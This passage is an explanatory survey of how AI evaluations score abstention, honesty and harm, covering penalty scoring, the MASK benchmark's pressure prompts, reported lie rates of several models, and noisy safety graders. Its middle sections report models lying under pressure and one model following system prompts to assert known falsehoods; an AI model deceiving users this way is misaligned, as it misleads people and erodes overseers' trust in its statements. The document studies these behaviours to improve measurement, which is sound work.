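The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy with no stated rule, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. It raises every score at all four penalties when the rules are stated.

Much of this effect comes from the penalty alone, since the check already helps at a penalty of 1 when the prompt doesn't mention the rule. The gain in accuracy under the stated rule also comes from a different procedure, in which the model no longer declines. The clearest benefit of stating the rule is that models adapt to it. Even without the check, stating the rule raises Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22.

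The models don't adapt enough, though. Kalai and colleagues found that the models declined more often as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use and measures how a model behaves by default. It makes sense to also run a test that states a threshold, to measure whether the model can adjust its caution when asked.

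### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

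In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 57%, but came third on the main score with 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, although its accuracy was at most 56%. Later in the year, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

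For the current version, 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

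This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. A low rate is little evidence of knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, 1%, which it could achieve by declining nearly everything it didn't know.

Combining this rate with accuracy can lower a model's score when it learns more answers. Artificial Analysis's general index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. Suppose non-hallucination is 1 minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 79% of questions right, gets 10.5% wrong and declines 10.5%. The two parts contribute 7.9 + 2.5 = 10.4 points. If the model then learns the answers to one percentage point of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 52.5%, and its total falls to 8.0 + 2.375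 = 10.375. A fixed penalty per wrong answer avoids this problem.

### Testing whether an abstention was warranted

Evaluators can label in advance which questions a model should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) does this and counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as successes. In its 50-item test, instructions to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from giving unsupported answers, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items. A second test had 100 questions without supporting context, all labelled "should abstain". A program that always declined would get full marks on it, so a test of this kind needs answerable questions too.

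Advance labels work only when the model must rely on supplied evidence, because whether it should decline a question answered from memory depends on what it knows. For questions answered from memory, the evaluator can ask the declined ones again and require an answer. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered an extra 61.7% of the SimpleQA questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other results stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had declined. Declining them was clearly sensible on average at any penalty of 1 or more for a wrong answer.

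Average accuracy on declined questions can hide cases where a model was too cautious. Suppose that, with L = 3, a model declines 400 questions and gets 120 of them (30%) right when it has to answer, well below the 75% threshold. But on 50 of the 400, it gives the same answer in ten out of ten attempts, and 45 of those answers are right. It should have answered these 50, which would have added 45 − 3 × 5 = 30 points. On the other 350, it is right only 21% of the time.

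The evaluator has to group questions without looking at the answer key, for example by how consistent the model's answers are. Counting "I don't know" as a mistake whenever the model later answers the question correctly would penalise the model for not making lucky guesses.

The wording of the option to decline can also matter. In a separate index for models that choose between fixed options, Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten phrasings of "I don't know". This makes a model less likely to score well just because it has learned to recognise one phrase.

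### Questions with no available answer

Some questions have no answer that the model could give under the test's rules. Scoring them like other questions either penalises an honest "I don't know" or rewards a lucky guess. The right response also depends on why the answer is unavailable:

| Question | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The opening year of a theatre, recorded only in a town archive that the model can't consult | "I don't know" |
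| The opening year of a theatre whose first play and opening ceremony fell in different years | Both years, or a request to clarify "open" |
| Whether the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is true | That the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it |

Suzuki and colleagues use the continuum hypothesis to show that a question without a yes-or-no answer can still have a correct response. A grader that accepts only "yes", "no" or "I don't know" would mark that response wrong.

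Unanswerable questions need a separate score because a combined score depends heavily on how many of them the test contains. If correct abstentions count as successes, a model that declines everything scores 10% on a test with 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The same model would score 50% if half the questions were unanswerable. An evaluator should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined responses to the answerable questions, and the share of unanswerable questions for which the model made up an answer.

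The tools a model may use affect which questions it can answer, so an evaluator should sort the questions again whenever those tools change.

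## Telling a dishonest answer from a mistaken one

A model can give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. If a prompt gives it a reason to misstate a fact, its answer may contradict the one it gives to a neutral prompt. A factuality test counts both this and ignorance as errors, but teaching the model more facts would fix only the ignorance. Evaluators therefore distinguish accuracy, which is whether a statement matches the world, from honesty, which is whether it matches what the model otherwise represents as true.

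Suppose the Harrow Lane Theatre opened in 1931. A user asks a model to draft a grant application in which the building's age matters, and an evaluator asks for the opening year in a separate, neutral conversation.

| Neutral answer | Opening date the grant requires | Year in the application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Before 1930 | 1931 | Honest and accurate |
| 1928 | After 1930 | 1928 | Honest but mistaken |
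| 1931 | Before 1930 | 1928 | Dishonest and inaccurate |
| 1928 | After 1930 | 1931 | Dishonest but accurate |

An evaluator who had only an application and an answer key couldn't tell an honest mistake from a lie, and would give full marks to a lie that happened to be true.

### How MASK compares two answers

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this comparison in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public, concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

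1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to give it a reason to misstate the fact. For example, it may have to write a press statement or continue a draft that contains a falsehood.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers the same neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions.
3. A grader converts each reply into a value for the proposition. If the neutral answers conflict, the item counts as "no belief". If the reply to the pressure prompt takes no clear position, it counts as evasive.
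4. A program compares the values. The model lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and its belief is accurate if it matches the truth.

"Belief" here means an answer that stays the same across neutral questions. Lying normally also requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues built into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply. For about a quarter of the items, they didn't ask the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts.

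These are some of the results, as percentages of all items:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also lied more often (0.60).

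The lie rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary use. Contributors wrote the prompts to make seven models from 2024 lie, and a filter kept only prompts that drew a dishonest response. This selection probably also favoured items on which an honest reply is easy to mistake for a lie, just as choosing questions that models miss favours questions with wrong answer keys. The lead authors reviewed nearly every item by hand, which should have removed many of the misjudged items.

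### Results for newer models

The Grok figures below come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The Claude figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Test | Lied |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK, modified by xAI | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | MASK, modified by xAI | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
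| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MASK | 9.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | MASK | 4.6% |

MASK-Rectified is xAI's variant of MASK, which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and aware of it. The drop from 27% to 0.67% therefore reflects both a new model and a more lenient rule, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

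Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate for the model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it labelled these claims as false but treated the request as "low-harm", so the evaluators are unlikely to have misread its beliefs.

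Two other studies of lie detectors use a stricter filter. *Did you lie?* (2026) keeps only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five neutral answers and requires them to be consistent and correct. A misread answer to an open trivia question will rarely match the right answer by chance, so this filter should let few misread beliefs through. But every belief that passes is true, so these tests can't include honest mistakes or lies that happen to be true.

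### How misread beliefs look like lies

An honesty score has an error floor too. Suppose a model never lies, but the evaluator misreads its belief on 5% of yes-or-no claims. The model's honest statements then contradict the recorded beliefs on those claims, so 5% of its answers look like lies.

Misreading a belief can also hide a lie. If every reply takes a side, the Rogan–Gladen correction for grader errors works here too, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 minus the misreading rate. With 5% of beliefs misread, an observed lie rate of 27% implies a true rate of about 24%, so the misreadings change the estimate only slightly. But with 2% misread and an observed rate of 4.6%, the true rate is 2.7%, and over 40% of the apparent lies are false alarms.

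If misreadings are independent, taking three readings and keeping only the claims on which they agree removes most of the errors. When each reading is right 95% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.95³ = 85.7% and all wrong with probability 0.05³ = 0.0125%. The evaluator drops the other 14% of claims and misreads the belief behind about 0.015% of the claims it keeps. Taking the majority reading instead keeps every claim but leaves 0.7% misread.

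Repeated readings are rarely independent. MASK repeats the neutral question word for word, so any misunderstanding caused by the wording is likely to recur. Suppose a model takes "opened" in the neutral question to mean the ribbon-cutting in January 1932. It then answers three times that the Harrow Lane Theatre did not open in 1931. Under pressure, it writes a press release about the theatre's first season and gives 1931, the year of the first play. The test records a lie even though both statements are honest.

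Suppose 2% of claims cause a misreading every time, and random slips on the rest bring the total for a single reading to 5%:

| Rule | Misread if all errors are independent | Misread if 2% of claims always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All three agree | 0.015% | 2.2% |

With these shared errors, requiring agreement leaves about 150 times as many misread beliefs as it would if the errors were independent. It also drops only 9% of the claims instead of 14%, so a low drop rate is not evidence that the readings are accurate. Asking differently worded questions is a better check than repeating the same question, which is why MASK's two related questions are useful.

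The readings also share a grader. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which uses MASK items, Claude checked 210 of the grader's verdicts blind and agreed with 89.5%. In 11 cases (5%), the two read the reply as asserting opposite versions of the fact. The study concludes that a few percent of any lie rate it reports is grader noise. This check would miss any reply that both models misread in the same way. Ren and colleagues compared 150 of their pipeline's final verdicts with human labels and found 86.4% agreement.

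They also report a stricter score, which counts an item as a lie if any of ten replies to the pressure prompt is a lie. GPT-4o's rate rises from 44.5% to 63.0% on this score. Some of this rise could come from grader error, because the grader has ten chances to wrongly label a reply a lie.

Another way to check for lying is to ask the model afterwards whether it lied. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this in a follow-up meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports agreed with the pipeline in 83.6% of the cases the pipeline had classed as honest or lying. The remaining disagreements aren't necessarily all pipeline errors, because GPT-4o may have stayed in the role the prompt gave it.

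### Whether a neutral answer reveals a belief

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot only plays roles and has no true voice behind them, so it makes little sense to speak literally of its beliefs. On this view, MASK compares two roles, perhaps a helpful assistant in the neutral conversation and a publicist in the pressured one, so a contradiction between them doesn't show that the model said something it believed to be false.

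*AI Deception* (2023) replies that role-play does little to change how deception works, since the output can still give people false beliefs. I find this a convincing reason to worry about false press releases, but it doesn't settle whether the neutral answer is a good measure of belief, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions about each case. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for each case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much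 less accurate. So it seems reasonable to treat a strong model as having beliefs that one can measure, with some noise.

But their cases gave the models no reason to lie, so the results don't show that beliefs stay the same under a pressure prompt. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs can shift while a model reasons. If a model reasons for longer about the pressure prompt than about the neutral question and changes its mind, its answer is sincere, but MASK will record a lie. A yes-or-no comparison also ignores how strong the belief was, so contradicting a claim held at 55% confidence counts as much as contradicting one held at 99%.

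Role-play could also change what a model represents as true, at least for the length of the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and that their beliefs change easily with context.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-playing changes what a model internally represents as true. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true from false statements using a model's internal activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompting alone changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representation of truth.

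Training had a deeper effect in some cases. On a scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, outdated claims that the character would have believed rose by 0.05 after light training on in-character answers and by 0.12 after fuller character training. When challenged, the lightly trained model defended such claims 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the fully trained one.

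MASK applies pressure only through prompts, so most of the contradictions it records probably aren't sincere changes of belief. But the probes may partly measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

People can disagree about whether a model is lying even when it clearly knows that its claim is false. If a company's system prompt asks for a character who thinks the moon landing was faked, one informed reader may call the reply a lie and another a performance. Such an item is ambiguous in the same way as a question with two defensible answers. MASK tried to avoid obvious fiction, while xAI changed the grading rule.

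The choice of rule can have practical consequences. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty in its risk framework, then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that a coding model's result on this test wasn't a serious concern. For Grok 4.5, it treated the MASK-Rectified rate as an indicator to track and set no pass mark. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by grading the same replies under both rules and publishing both rates.

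### Excluding unstable beliefs or reporting them

MASK's main honesty score is the share of all items on which the model did not lie, so items on which it has no stable belief raise the score, as Scale Labs acknowledges on its *MASK* leaderboard page. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4, although Llama was honest on only 13.9% of items. Nearly all the rest of Llama's score comes from evasive replies and items with no stable belief.

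A low lie rate can also come from broken output. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* describes a version of the reasoning model QwQ that rarely lied after training. On 32% of the pressure prompts, its reasoning never ended, and about 10% of its replies answered a made-up question.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* suggested instead counting only items on which the model was clearly honest or clearly lied. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest on 64% of items and Llama 3.2 1B on 51%, which is about what coin flips would give on yes-or-no claims. One of the benchmark's authors replied that they had also tried excluding items without a belief, but weren't sure it was fair to compare models on different sets of items. They preferred to keep evasive replies in the total, since a model that always evades tells no outright lies. However,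 MASK also counts misleading omissions as evasion.

When Ren and colleagues excluded the items on which a model had no belief, the link between training compute and lying weakened but didn't disappear. In the LessWrong post, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

Exclusion doesn't remove every item on which the model has no belief. If a model answers yes-or-no questions at random, it has a 1/4 chance of giving the same answer three times and a 1/4 chance of giving two related answers that fit. One item in 16 therefore passes as a belief, and half of those, about 3% of the total, will look like lies when the model guesses again under pressure. More items will pass if the model tends to say "yes" when unsure.

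Exclusion can also remove real beliefs. In the example with independent misreadings, the model had a stable belief about every claim, but the agreement rule still dropped 14% of the claims. An evaluator can reword the dropped claims and ask about them again to see how many the model had misread.

It is safer to report honest, lying, evasive and no-belief shares separately, with the number of items in each. To compare two models, the evaluator can also report their lie rates on the items where both have a stable belief. If one model is weak, these items will tend to be about well-known facts, so the comparison may not hold for obscure ones.

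## How label noise distorts safety evaluations

Many safety evaluations estimate how often a model gives a harmful response, such as working instructions for a weapon. People or model graders label each response, and they make the same kinds of mistakes as on factual questions. These mistakes distort the estimate more here because harmful responses are usually rare, so even with a low false alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber correct flags.

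Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 0.5% are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful responses (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (98% specificity).

| True harmful rate | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 2.44% | 82% |
| 0.25% | 22.5 | 199.5 | 2.22% | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.00% | 100% |

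The reported rate is nearly five times the true one. If the developer halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only from 2.44% to 2.22%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true rate of 0.5% if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly, but a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can distort the result badly. If the actual false alarm rate is 2%, an evaluator who estimates it at 1.5% gets a corrected figure of 1.06%, and one who estimates it at 2.5% gets a figure below zero. Measuring a 2% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless responses with reliable human labels.

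Real graders often have far more false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions. The judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A grader with a 9% false alarm rate and 90% sensitivity would report a harmful rate of 9.4% for the model in the example.

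The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless items the test contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a hijacked run above a clean one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are hijacked, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flags 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs that look suspicious. An evaluator who measures the false alarm rate only on suspicious-looking runs, then uses it to correct scores from everyday use, will therefore overcorrect.

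### When missed harms make a system look safe

A grader with few false alarms can miss many unsafe responses. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used regional AI regulations to build a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, along with a guard model called BabelGuard. The larger version of BabelGuard caught only 49% of the unsafe responses, with a false alarm rate that rounded to 0.00. The responses were deliberately borderline, so it would probably catch more of the blatantly unsafe ones.

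A grader with 49% sensitivity and no false alarms would report 0.245% for a model whose true rate is 0.5%. Every flag would be correct, so an evaluator who reviewed only the flagged responses would find no grading errors. A false alarm rate of 0.4% also rounds to 0.00, but it would raise the reported rate to 0.64% and make most of the flags false.

Missed harms can make a model that has become worse look better. Suppose an update makes harmful replies more subtle. Their true rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, but the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 49%. With no false alarms, the reported rate falls from 0.45% to 0.39%.

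Finding no harmful responses is also weak evidence of safety. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 sampled runs of a model typically contain no failures, which leaves the failure rate unknown. With no failures in 2,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 0.3% if the grader misses half the failures. At a million responses a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 harmful responses daily.

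*ALE* and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the original model's failure rate from a modified version that fails more often. This should also reduce the effect of false alarms, since a larger share of the flags will be real failures. The method can't correct for harms that the grader misses in both versions.

### Labelling the prompt and labelling the response

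A model can give a harmless reply to a harmful request, so a prompt's label doesn't show whether the response was harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label the responses. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but Gemini labeled only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses as harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the prompt–response pairs, about what coin flips would give.

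Prompt labels would also give all seven models practically the same harmful rate, because the models all answered the same prompts. The models' actual rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%. Only 18 prompts drew a harmful response from every model, while 491 drew one from some models but not others.

Part of the mismatch arises because two of the four datasets define "malicious" prompts as attempts to override a system's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful. Prompt labels are still the right kind for testing a filter that screens requests before the model answers.

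### How much labels depend on who assigns them

Raters can agree on most labels and still report very different harmful rates. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of the pairs. The two people and Gemini all gave the same label to 90.29% of them, but one person marked 161 responses as harmful (15.3%), the other 103 (9.8%), and Gemini 163 (15.5%).

The two people agreed mostly on harmless responses. The published figures imply that, of the 171 pairs at least one person marked as harmful, both marked 93. The figures also imply that Gemini's false alarm rate was 2.8% by one person's labels and 7.3% by the other's. Neither rate is safe to use for correcting the 3.66% rate in the full dataset, because Gemini flagged 15.5% of the audited pairs, so the audit evidently contained a much larger share of harmful or borderline cases.

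Model annotators disagree with each other too. BeaverTails is a widely used set of prompts and responses with safety labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models and three Qwen models relabel its responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so each model applied its own idea of what is unsafe. A clear policy might have reduced the disagreement.

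People changed even more labels in a study of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and responses for training safety classifiers. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts that a group of classifiers rated 35–65% likely to be harmful. Six students then labelled 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels.

The students kept the original label for 72.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share of prompts labeled harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points. Labels on adversarial prompts, which might disguise a request as fiction or research, changed most. The students changed 18.7% of these prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

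Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts for their difficulty, so the 27.5% of labels that changed can't be taken as an error rate for WildGuardMix. Many of the changes may not be corrections either. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, which implies that two of them would disagree on about 22% of such prompts if half were harmful.

In BabelSafe, agreement with the dataset's labels also varied more with difficulty than with language. In each language setting, ten people labelled 20 items of each of four types, with the relevant safety rule shown to them. They matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time on average. Average agreement ranged from 80% to 84% across languages, but it was 88.1% for the simplest queries and 72.6% for responses.

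Even the majority label from the ten people matched the dataset's label on only 82.7% of the responses. Zhao and colleagues had kept only items that at least four of five models labeled the same way, but this filter evidently left many that people found debatable.

### Careless labels, unclear policies and different values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement, which need different remedies. They studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from the conversation's content, then compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels.

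| Cause | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or mistaken labelling | Raters marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Training, clearer instructions and second checks |
| Unclear policy | The chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't cover this | A rule for such cases |
| Different values | Millennials objected when the chatbot met a flat-Earth claim by changing the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it | A decision about whose judgement the test should use |

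The examples of unclear policy and different values both involve changing the subject, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that these causes can be hard to tell apart. An evaluator can write a rule for the disputed case and ask people to label it again. If the labelers understand the rule but still consider the reply harmful, more instructions won't change their view.

Second checks can reduce careless labelling with moderate extra work. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected human labels for 11,100 responses to attempts to bypass models' safeguards. If the first person's score and the scores of two models differed by more than two points out of ten, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. This procedure still misses any mistake that the first person and both models share.

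Making a policy more precise is the natural way to fix unclear wording for human raters, but it works less well for model graders, which often keep applying the standards they learned in training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges modified policies, one of which classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual test, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

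Most of the judges understood rules of this kind and had little trouble with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges followed the modified policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. An evaluator with an unusual policy should therefore test the grader on cases where that policy differs from common practice. Financial advice and other regulated topics also need extra checks, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found model judges less reliable there than on explicit harms such as violence.

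### Minority judgements and a single written policy

Most safety datasets settle disagreements by majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset objected to some responses that the majority considered safe. Training a model only on the majority's labels leaves out these objections. This omission is serious if a harm falls mainly on a minority. For example, if 30% of raters object to a joke and nearly all of them belong to the group it mocks, a majority label of "safe" discards the judgement of the people most likely to recognise the harm.

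Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that the combined classifier also flags what those groups find harmful. This can greatly increase false alarms. If ten groups each wrongly flag 2% of harmless responses, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 18%. Training a model on these labels would probably also make it refuse more harmless requests.

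A single written policy has practical advantages. Developers know the standard in advance, different evaluators can apply it, and a pass/fail test needs a definite answer for each response. It's also easier to settle whether a response breaks a specific rule than whether it is harmful in general. But someone has to choose the rule, and high agreement about whether a response follows the rule doesn't show that people accept the rule itself.

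Evaluators can score responses against a written policy and also record each rater's own judgement of harm, which gives them most of the benefits of both methods. The report can then include the share of passing responses that many raters, or most raters in one group, considered harmful. This takes more of raters' time than a majority vote because they answer two questions per response, but it keeps disagreement with the policy separate from mistakes in applying it.

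### Pass/fail limits

Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 0.5% of its responses are harmful. If the developer applies this limit directly to the reported rate, the grader from the first example will fail even a harmless model, whose reported rate would be about 2%. A grader with 49% sensitivity and no false alarms could pass a model with a true rate of nearly 1%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit to the grader's scale by calculating the rate the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit.

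For the grader in the first example, this is 2.44%. The model passes only if its reported rate is below 2.44% by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

That margin can cause even a harmless model to fail. Suppose the evaluator estimates the grader's error rates from 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, then grades 10,000 new ones. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, the formula in *Noisy but Valid* allows the grader to flag at most about 1.67% of responses. A harmless model would usually fail, because the grader would wrongly flag about 2% of its responses. The evaluator would need human labels for about 4,000 harmless responses to give that model an even chance of passing.

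For limits this low, it's cheaper to have people label the model's own responses. If they find no harmful responses in a random sample of 598, the true rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail this test about 45% of the time, so a larger sample that allows a few harmful responses is fairer.

If people wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, a sample of 598 will contain about six false flags. Someone should review every flag, which takes little work when there are so few. Missed harms are harder to correct, because finding them means rechecking responses that the first person passed.

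### Comparing models

False alarms also make real differences between models harder to detect. With perfect labels, about 9,400 responses per model give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harmful rate from 0.5% to 0.25%. With the grader from the first example, the same chance requires about 74,000 responses per model.

If the grader's error rate differs between models, it can also reverse their order. Suppose the model with the 0.25% rate often explains why a request is dangerous, and the grader wrongly flags 2.5% of its harmless replies. Its reported rate is then 2.72%, compared with 2.44% for the model that gives harmful replies twice as often.

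The instructions given to a grader can have a larger effect than this. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests for testing whether models comply. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses to these requests using 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

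DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models under every version of the instructions, but the order of models with similar harmful rates changed. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89 across the instructions. It fell to 0.74 when Zhang also varied the judge model.

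Copyright requests account for most of this variation. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across the instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Judges have to decide whether paraphrasing a protected text counts as harmful, so a specific rule about paraphrases might stabilise the scores more than a better judge would.

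*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) compared two graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on HarmBench responses from 16 small models. Each grader could mark a response as harmful, ambiguous or safe, and they agreed on 75% of the responses. However, Llama marked 15.6% as harmful and GPT-4o only 6.8%. In 263 cases, one grader chose "harmful" and the other "safe", and Llama chose "harmful" in all but 2 of them.

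Rankings in that study were unstable even with a single grader. GPT-4o marked 55% of the responses as ambiguous, and changing how these were scored moved a model by an average of 7.4 places out of 16. GPT-4o applied this label most often to responses that were hard to interpret. The problem is probably much smaller for today's leading models, which rarely write incoherent responses.

*MUSE* (2026) reports a similar gap between graders. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed on 83.7% of 190 chatbot turns, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of all 190 as complying with harmful requests, while GPT-5.2 labeled only 4.7% that way.

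Label noise can also distort comparisons between attacks on a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that the judges overstated how often attacks succeeded. One attack can therefore seem more effective than another because it produces more text that the judge wrongly counts as a success.

### Classifiers trained on the same labels

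Developers also use safety labels to train guard models, which block harmful prompts or responses. Suppose a training set has 35,000 responses, of which 3.7% are harmful, and labellers wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. Even if they catch every harmful response, about a third of the examples labelled "harmful" will be harmless.

Random mistakes partly average out during training, but a classifier can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard model whose developers used another model to recheck the training labels. The recheck changed about 21% of the labels, mostly by clearing items that had been wrongly marked as failures. That percentage measures disagreement with one model, so some of the changes may be new mistakes.

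Relabelling can improve a guard model, though the gain may be small. When Ferrao and colleagues replaced the WildGuardMix labels with the students' labels and kept the prompts and training method the same, the average F1 on separate tests rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain was probably small partly because the students' labels were also noisy.

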